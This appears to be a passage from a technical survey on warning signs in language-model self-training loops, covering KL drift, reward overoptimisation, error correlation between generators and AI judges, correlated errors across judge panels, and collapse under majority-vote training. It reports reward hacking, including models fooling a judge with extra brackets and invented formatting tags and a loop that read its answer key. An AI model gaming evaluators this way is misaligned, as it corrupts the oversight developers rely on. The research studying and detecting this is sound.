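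A healthy loop can slow down in the same way. Suppose the training mixture in the normal-distribution example contains 10% original data at every generation, and each new model again has 10% less variance than its training data. The variance settles at 0.47 instead of going to zero. By generation 20, step drift is only a few millionths of a nat, and cumulative drift has levelled off at about 0.17 nats from original to current and 0.11 in the other direction. Without original data, step drift never falls, so an alarm triggered by falling step drift would miss that collapsing loop and flag the stable one.

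Averaging over the prompts can also hide a loss of variety. If two prompts have representations of 1 and 3 in one generation and both have 2 in the next, the average stays at 2 and S_g is zero, even though the model no longer distinguishes between the two prompts. Comparing main directions cannot detect variation that shrinks equally in every direction.

Zhang's experiments provide little evidence for S_g on its own, because Zhang used it only as a backup to entropy and gave no numerical threshold for it.

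### Reward and distance from the starting model

The best-known link between drift and damage comes from training against reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

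The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With d = √D(current‖initial), the gain in gold score followed

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats and disappears at 25 nats. Under this formula, the gain always disappears at four times the divergence at which it peaked, compared with about 7.4 times under the formula for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then confirmed it at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

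Such a curve could provide a warning threshold, but only for a method and proxy that the developer has already calibrated against a trusted score. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. They also note that some changes increase divergence without affecting the proxy or the trusted score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. Within one method, however, the trusted score peaked at nearly the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

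*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners also monitor KL during training as a cruder check, because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

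How much drift is useful may depend on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a September preprint, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

σ √(2 min{B, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here B is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of preference comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once B exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot raise the limit. If p = 1, B reaches the logarithm at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the useful drift.

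They tested how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As predicted, the gain grew roughly with √ln M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. With the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about equally well.

The formula limits how much drift can help but does not predict when it starts to cause harm. In the theory, the ideal proxy's score for an answer equals that answer's expected true reward given the data, so optimising against it never lowers expected true reward, and harm requires a worse proxy. The limit still matters for a self-training loop with a fixed evaluator because it applies to cumulative drift, and letting each generation drift another few nats gives the evaluator no new information.

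### Does distance predict forgetting?

Drift on a new task can predict how much performance a model loses on old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded success. The divergence D(base‖fine-tuned), measured only on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across their language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

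In the image experiment, several sets of labels were equally correct. As a stronger test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set would move the model least and trained it on that set. The model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the distance moved itself affects forgetting, at least in that simple setting.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on new tasks with much less drift than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model moves away from a reference model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage in models of up to 8 billion parameters and attributes it to training on the model's own current outputs. Removing the penalty usually made little difference to forgetting, but it did affect forgetting in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

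Their explanation uses the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises D(target‖model), which favours covering everything in the target, while reinforcement learning minimises D(model‖target). In a simulation with a single bell curve, learning the new task reduced the overlap with the old one by 64% under the first objective and 70% under the second. With two bell curves, one for each task, the first objective reduced the overlap by 12% and the second left the old curve largely intact. The reinforcement learning objective, which seems more likely to abandon old knowledge, can therefore preserve it better when the model can represent both tasks separately.

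### Beneficial and harmful drift

KL divergence does not distinguish improvement from decline. If a model originally answers half of its questions correctly, an improvement to 80% and a decline to 20% both give D(current‖original) = 0.19 nats when answers are classed only as right or wrong.

The same restriction on drift can therefore help or hurt. In the 2026 ICML paper *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A fixed program checked the answers in some runs, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model graded them in others. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

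| Model and reward | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty mostly held back useful learning in the smaller model. With the judge, it prevented the larger model from losing nearly all its accuracy. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge had the correct answer to every problem. The results for the smaller model are averages of three runs.

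Updating the KL penalty's reference model during training can work better than keeping it fixed. In a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference with the current model. A 1-billion-parameter model then won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, up from 62.2% with a fixed reference, and no fixed penalty strength matched it. Three of the four models tested improved, and the fourth did about equally well. They argue that the resets lead training to regions where the reward model is more accurate. A developer who uses this method still needs a separate, permanent reference for monitoring, because the penalty's KL value returns to zero at every reset.

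Comparing a model with both its starting point and human text can help distinguish beneficial from harmful drift. In Zhang's unregulated GPT-2 run, the early improvement in perplexity means the model moved 0.30 nats per token closer to human text over two generations, even as its predictions changed. By generation 10, it had moved 2.20 nats per token away again. Both changes would have counted as drift if measured only by distance from generation 0.

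Even distance from human text does not fully describe a model's condition. In the same run, perplexity was almost identical at generations 1 and 3, but entropy was much lower at generation 3. After generation 3, perplexity doubled instead of improving.

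## Correlation between the generator's errors and the evaluator's

Entropy, coverage and drift describe a model's output. In a loop with an evaluator, the damage also depends on which wrong answers the evaluator accepts. Scattered evaluator mistakes mostly slow learning, but if the evaluator keeps accepting the generator's own errors, they become training data. Error correlation measures how far the evaluator's mistakes coincide with the generator's.

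### Defining error correlation

For each item, let G = 1 if the generator's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V = 1 if the evaluator's verdict is wrong, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Write a for the generator's accuracy, f for the false-acceptance rate and r for the false-rejection rate, the share of right answers that the evaluator rejects. The generator errs with probability 1 − a, and the evaluator errs with probability

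e = (1 − a)f + ar

Both err only when the evaluator accepts a wrong answer, which happens with probability (1 − a)f. The covariance is that probability minus the product of the two separate error probabilities:

(1 − a)f − (1 − a)[(1 − a)f + ar] = a(1 − a)(f − r)

Its sign depends only on whether the evaluator accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejects right ones. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation:

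(f − r) √[a(1 − a)] / √[e(1 − e)]

An evaluator that accepts everything has f = 1 and r = 0. Its verdict is wrong exactly when the answer is wrong, so e = 1 − a and the correlation is 1. If the evaluator rejects everything, the correlation is −1.

Error correlation and evaluator accuracy are different measures. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and three evaluators each give 20 wrong verdicts on those answers.

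| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Error correlation | Right answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0.61 | 75% |
| Balanced | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 0 | 86% |
| Strict | 0 of 40 | 20 of 60 | −0.41 | 100% |

All three evaluators are 80% accurate, but a quarter of the lenient evaluator's training set is wrong, while the strict evaluator's contains no errors.

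If the evaluator only accepts or rejects the generator's outputs, its agreement with the generator is its acceptance rate, which is 80%, 56% and 40% in the example. A high rate can mean that the generator is good or that the evaluator is lenient.

An evaluator has self-preference if it rates its own output above equally good output from other models. An evaluator that accepts 70% of wrong answers, whichever model wrote them, has no self-preference, but its errors correlate strongly with the generator's if it also accepts most right answers. An evaluator that accepts 6% of its own wrong answers and 2% of other models' has a clear self-preference, but its errors may have almost no correlation with the generator's.

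A positive correlation does not prove that the two models share a misconception. An evaluator that ignores the answers and accepts 80% of them at random will accept 80% of the wrong ones (f = 0.8) and reject 20% of the correct ones (r = 0.2). If the generator is right half the time, this leniency alone produces an error correlation of 0.6, so f and r are worth reporting separately alongside the correlation.

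### The judge–truth gap

In the preprint *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured these quantities in a loop where a language model judged its own answers. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected answers to the same question. The main experiment ran two rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. Zhou switched off the model's usual reasoning so that it would produce many wrong answers for the loop to work on.

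To audit the loop, Zhou used a hidden answer key: correct answers to the 1,319 test questions, which the judge never saw and training never used. Over the experiment, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The difference between acceptance and accuracy is the judge–truth gap:

acceptance rate − a = (1 − a)f − ar

It grew from 51 to 74 percentage points, so about 70% of the final gap existed before any training.

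The training reward caused the growth. When Zhou based the reward on correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap changed by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three points. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were cleanly laid out and shorter on average than before. Their errors were in the arithmetic.

Zhou does not report error correlations, but the published rates are enough to calculate them. For the first seed, the false-acceptance rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%, while the false-rejection rate stayed near 3.5%. Together with the accuracies above, these rates give an error correlation of about 0.50 before self-play and 0.79 after it. The 0.79 figure is approximate because the accuracy after training is an average over three seeds.

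The gap can never exceed 1 − a, because an acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it if accuracy is measured at the same time. It becomes a testable prediction when a developer uses the accuracy from before training and assumes that training will not change it much. The table compares this limit with the results, and its two gap columns are in percentage points.

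| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

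The gap changed little in the two high-accuracy controls. With reasoning on, however, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers. If accuracy stayed at 83.6%, this implies an error correlation of about 0.7, close to the value in the badly inflated run. The gap was small mainly because the model made few errors. A developer relying on error correlation alone as a warning sign would have stopped both runs.

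Zhou also proposes a risk score that a developer can calculate before training, f(1 − a), which is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. It nearly equals the starting gap when the judge rejects few right answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it is 0.651 × 0.791 = 0.51. Zhou reports that the score correctly ranks settings across answer formats and model families, but it did not correctly rank the four Qwen3 sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score, 0.30, but the second-largest final gap, 62 points. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 and had the smallest gap, 53 points. The audits used 128 questions each, so these differences in gap could be due to chance, but the results suggest that the score is better at separating safe settings from dangerous ones than at ranking the dangerous ones.

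A score of this kind may also help identify which flaw a loop will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied each flaw's false-acceptance rate by how often the starting model produced it. The product predicted which flaw reinforcement learning exploited first.

### Keeping the answer key hidden

Without outside answers to check against, a rising acceptance rate looks like progress. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a judge that had to infer its own grading criteria from conversations. It reports that each round seemed reasonable, but quality collapsed, and the collapse was "invisible from within the loop".

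The self-training loop must also have no access to the answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports an optimisation loop that read the answer key it was supposed to be tested against. It also describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the examples used to tune it, but only 52% on the full collection. An audit therefore needs questions that nobody has used to train the generator or adjust the evaluator.

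A small audit can detect a large gap. At the starting rates in Zhou's main experiment, an audit of 128 questions estimates the gap to within about 9 percentage points, and the full set of 1,319 narrows that to about 3. Correct answers can also be used for training, but those answers are then no longer hidden.

### Why more judges help less than expected

Wrong answers can still pass when several judges must all accept them. Zhou re-scored the trained model's answers with judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and accepted an answer only if all three did. On average over three seeds, 65% of the wrong answers were still accepted, and the figure was 55% for the seed with the best result.

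Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their verdicts were independent, all three would accept 0.5³ = 12.5%. But because every judge is more likely to accept the plausible ones, all three accept (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2 = 26%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, this rises to 0.8³ = 51%.

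More generally, let q_i(s) be the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer of plausibility s. If each q_i rises with s and the judges are otherwise independent, then

E[q_1(s) q_2(s) q_3(s)] ≥ E[q_1(s)] E[q_2(s)] E[q_3(s)]

Zhou extends the argument to every voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. No such rule can reliably reject the errors that every judge finds convincing. The argument does not apply to a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as whether a calculation is correct.

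In the experiment, the pairwise correlations between the judges' acceptances of wrong answers were 0.29 to 0.38. But shared errors explain only part of why all three judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would still all have accepted 47%, because two of the three accepted more than 90% on their own. The strictest judge, Llama, accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only about two percentage points.

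Training against the whole panel did not change true accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Other studies put a number on the loss of independence. If k judges have equal error rates and every pair has an error correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be for independent judges. The panel therefore provides as much evidence as

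k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. An "error" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100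 human annotators, and many of the items are ambiguous, so some shared errors may be defensible readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that stronger judges can be less independent when choosing the better of two responses. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4. These three models come from different companies, so changing supplier does not guarantee independent errors.

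Greater independence does not always make a panel more accurate. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of the resulting eleven-model panel was right on 91.5% of items, up from 90.0%, but a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the eleven-model panel did best.

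The average correlation between judges' errors can fall while the panel's decisions get worse. In a panel of five, three judges with the same blind spot can decide every vote, but they account for only three of the ten pairs in the average. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such groups before choosing a voting rule.

### Errors that models share

Models make many of the same mistakes even when nobody has trained one against the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors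 in common, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for developer and architecture.

The random baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true, so part of the overlap may come from the questions. This matters little in a self-training loop, because an evaluator that favors the same wrong option as the generator will accept the error either way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%.

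Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they had made the same mistake. More accurate models were underrated, because the judges marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. In a loop with a fixed evaluator, the judge–truth gap could therefore shrink or turn negative as the generator becomes more accurate than the evaluator, even though the evaluator still accepts the errors they share.

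In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a similarity measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement says little about shared errors. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

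Unlike the correlation between two models' errors, this measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. This correlation was weaker but still present after controlling for the models' true accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). Preventing a model from judging its own answers does not remove this bias, because a closely related model may share it.

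Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more similar as capability increased. They also found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes. These are associations, because the researchers did not vary similarity experimentally. Both findings suggest that a self-training loop benefits from an evaluator whose errors differ from the generator's.

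A model may also judge answers poorly when it cannot improve them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked models to repair them, with and without simulated user feedback. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of repairs by a smaller model, one successful and one not. Gemini picked the successful repair in 87.7% of pairs when it could fix the planted error without feedback, and in 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

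Difficulty could explain this result, since a hard error is hard both to repair and to recognise. On errors that Qwen3-8B could repair only with feedback, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Qwen3-8B itself. But an AI judge also decided which repairs had succeeded. Its decisions matched human annotations well for the planted errors (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81) but poorly for feedback from real conversations (0.24). The experiment involved no training, so it shows overlapping weaknesses but not whether a training loop would amplify them.

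Checking answers with a program does not always avoid shared errors. If the generator also writes the tests or the answer key, it can repeat its own misunderstanding in them. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes a loop that ran code to check answers, in which the key was consistent with the program but the program contained the error. A majority vote among a model's own samples can also repeat the model's errors.

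### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou's judge worked on its own, it correctly answered 93% of the questions it had misjudged. Telling it to recompute the answer before judging did not help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers after self-play. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first and accepted the generator's answer only if the two matched. The judge could see the generator's answer in both cases.

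The 1.2% is about one answer, because this audit used only 128 questions. But when Zhou hid the generator's answer completely and repeated the test on all 1,319 questions, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% after.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-acceptance rate is therefore

P(judge wrong | generator wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

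which cannot exceed the judge's error rate on the questions that the generator gets wrong. Here that limit was about 7%. The 71.9% under the recompute prompt was far above it, so the judge can't have been working independently of the answer it saw.

Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training reward. Over two rounds and three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

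The experiment was unusually favourable to this method, because the generator had its reasoning switched off while the judge could solve the problems. In a loop where both have the same abilities, the judge will often fail on the same questions as the generator. If the judge also fails on 80% of the questions the generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will still accept 48% of the generator's wrong answers. In a later experiment with a Gemma generator, the independent solver could write 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so extra computation may account for some of the improvement.

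Zhou's programming test illustrates this limit. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose one. Having the judge solve the problem first increased the judge–truth gap from 59 to 64 points when the judge was the same small model, but reduced it from 38 to 23 when the judge was an 8-billion-parameter model. The method also needs answers that can be compared reliably, which rules out most essays and stories.

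### Does correlation rise before accuracy falls?

Accuracy never fell in Zhou's experiments, so they do not establish that error correlation gives early warning. In an extension to five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy changed by +2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The loop made the evaluator less useful but did not reduce the generator's accuracy, and the calculated correlation rose with acceptance. The published rates for the main experiment cover only before and after the loop, so the order of the changes cannot be determined from them.

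The runs with Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers, are a harder test because some of them did not show inflated acceptance. In three of five seeds, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance did not rise. All five started from the same model, with 24% accuracy and a 54% false-acceptance rate, so no score calculated before training could have told them apart. After training, the inflated runs had higher false-acceptance rates and many more answers cut off for length, but these signs appeared at the same audit as the inflation.

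The flawed evaluator from the first section shows how correlation could, in principle, rise early. It could detect some of the errors in that loop but not a few others. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) also divides errors this way to model self-training. The table adds the error correlation and the judge–truth gap to the earlier results.

| Generation | Accuracy | Error correlation | Judge–truth gap, in points |
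|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.3% | 0.27 | −5 |
| 3 | 95.5% | 0.53 | −5 |
| 10 | 91.3% | 0.66 | 0 |
| 20 | 78.5% | 0.81 | +14 |
| 30 | 56.0% | 0.89 | +38 |

Correlation rises from the first generation, while accuracy starts to fall only in generation 4. The gap does not become positive until generation 11, because the evaluator rejects 10% of right answers, which offsets the wrong answers it accepts.

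But correlation also rises in harmless loops. It levels off at 0.43 when the evaluator accepts 90% of both undetectable errors and right answers. When the evaluator accepts 97% of both, correlation reaches 0.70, although accuracy never declines. An alarm threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm in that loop would not be reached in the failing one until about generation 12, when accuracy has already dropped below 90%. As with the false-acceptance rate, part of the rise comes from filtering out detectable errors.

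The overall false-acceptance rate also can't be used to distinguish the failing loop from the harmless ones early on, because it mixes detectable and undetectable errors. A developer could instead sort audited wrong answers into recurring types and compare each type's acceptance rate with that of right answers. Any type that passes more often than right answers will become more common relative to them if the loop keeps selecting in the same way.

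Both this comparison and error correlation require known correct answers, which can also be used to measure accuracy directly. The two measures are therefore useful as early warnings only if they change measurably before accuracy does. Such a change is hard to measure when the generator is doing well, because there are few wrong answers. At 95.5% accuracy, where the example loop peaks, an audit of 128 questions would include about six wrong answers, and a false-acceptance rate based on six answers can have a standard error of 20 percentage points. Finding 100 wrong answers would take about 2,200 questions.

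## When the model's own votes are the reward

Majority-vote training, a common form of label-free reinforcement learning, has no separate evaluator. The most common final answer among a model's responses to a problem becomes the label. Responses that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.

### How a majority grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, derive how one update changes the vote. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards based on answers that a program can check.) Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model before the update, so a small β permits large changes. If p is the majority answer's share of the responses, the best possible update raises it to

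p′ = p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). The probabilities of all other answers shrink by the same factor. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

Suppose β = 1.44, which doubles the odds at each update, and a model gives three answers 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The table compares a problem where the 40% answer is right with one where the 35% answer is right.

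| Updates | Majority share (the reward) | Answer entropy, in nats | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong | Reward accuracy if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 1.08 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 0.97 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 0.77 | 72.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 0.54 | 84.2% | 9.2% | 6.6% |

Reward and entropy are identical in the two cases, but accuracy more than doubles in one and falls by about three-quarters in the other. Reward accuracy, in the last column, is the share of responses that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. It stays at 100% when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, only the responses with the third answer get the correct reward, which is 0.

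Real updates move only part of the way to p′. He and colleagues prove that the majority share still approaches 100% as long as the majority answer never changes. They checked this by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 responses per update. The leading answers started with shares of 7% to 15%, reached 80% to 91% by step 20 and exceeded 98% by step 50. Their usual runs sample only eight responses per problem. In 66% of such groups, an answer with a 15% share appears no more than once, so the early labels depend partly on chance.

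If each problem followed this process independently, average accuracy would rise and then level off, as in the sharpening example in the first section. Accuracy can fall later only if some majority answers change from right to wrong, or if training on some problems damages the answers to others.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training did as well as or better than training on correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

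Nearly every setting tested eventually failed, but the timing varied widely. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per problem and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass over the data, about 270 steps. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most of those updates relied on votes from an outdated model. Adding a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

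In the preprint *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked label accuracy, the share of problems whose majority answer is right, in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Label accuracy fell continually before the sharp decline in test performance. They found similar trends with another small model, Phi-4-mini, and with a set of logic puzzles.

Excluding every problem with a wrong label stabilized training. This suggests that wrong labels drive the collapse, but the exclusion also changed which problems the model trained on. Identifying the wrong labels required knowing the correct answers. The analysis establishes the order of events but gives no lead time or false-alarm rate.

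Measuring label accuracy requires correct answers for only a small sample of the training problems. Checking the labels on 200 randomly chosen problems, just over 1% of a 17,000-problem training set, would estimate accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. Using the same problems for each check would make changes in accuracy easier to detect.

Low label accuracy does not always mean a model is deteriorating. An experiment by He and colleagues trained a model only on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, label accuracy was consistently zero, yet scores on two competition tests improved. In a separate experiment, two models learned arithmetic puzzles by checking their own answers. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 and then recovered to more than 50%, while the true success rate kept rising.

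The accuracy of the training labels can also give no warning of collapse. In an extreme test, He and colleagues had the model vote once on each of 1,024 problems, then trained it on those votes for 1,024 updates. The labels never changed, so their accuracy could not fall, but the model's scores on all three competition tests fell to zero. Repeating the vote with the current model would probably have revealed the damage.

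Wang and colleagues also tested whether a limited number of correct answers could prevent collapse. They used a classifier to select 20% of the problems for labeling. Of the rest, they kept the problems whose votes were classified as reliable and discarded the others. On the logic puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 85% with this method, compared with 26% using votes alone, 30% when the problems to label were chosen at random, and 90% with correct answers for every problem.

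Answer entropy was an unreliable guide to which problems to label. Labelling the problems with the highest answer entropy gave the 4-billion-parameter model an average of only 13%, worse than random selection. The same rule gave the 8-billion-parameter model 30%, compared with 11% for random selection.

### How the warning signs depend on the reward

Other label-free rewards use the model's confidence instead of a vote. He et al. compared four of these with majority voting, tuning the settings for each.

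| Reward | How it scores a response | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass over the data |
| Self-certainty | Average divergence of the next-token predictions from a uniform distribution | Slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass over the data |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all its tokens | Very short responses |
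| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of its tokens | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average next-token entropy | Repetitive text |

Arithmetic explains the last three results. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 under the probability reward and a 100-token response scores 0.00003, so shorter responses score higher. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that advantage, since both responses then score −0.105. But if the model adds 100 repeated tokens to the longer response, each with a probability of 0.999, its average rises to −0.053.

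Response length is therefore a useful warning only if the developer knows which way it should move when training fails. A sudden drop suggests trouble under the probability reward, while padding with repeated text should make responses longer under the two entropy rewards. Length can also increase in successful training. Wang and colleagues report a substantial increase in a run that used only correct answers.

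The token-level entropy reward is negative predictive entropy, so falling entropy and rising reward are the same measurement, and entropy can't serve as a separate warning sign. The other rewards also make the model more confident by design.

Under majority voting, entropy fell faster than in training with correct answers. A developer could watch for this faster fall, but would need a comparable run with correct answers to know the normal rate. Higher starting entropy did not necessarily delay collapse. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the base model started with higher entropy than a fine-tuned version but collapsed sooner. He and colleagues conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and cannot by itself predict how well a model will train.

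The reward is the least informative signal because it rises both when the model learns and when it collapses. In a run on just 32 problems, the reward approached its maximum and the model did not collapse.

Label accuracy is the most direct signal, but what it measures depends on the reward. For majority voting, it measures whether the most common answer is right, and for the confidence rewards, whether the response with the highest reward is right.

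That second version helped predict the direction of training on individual problems. He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. In 22 cases, training reinforced the initial answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and in both cases the highest-reward response was usually right during training. One answer changed from right to wrong, and in that case the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

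### Why more problems make training less stable

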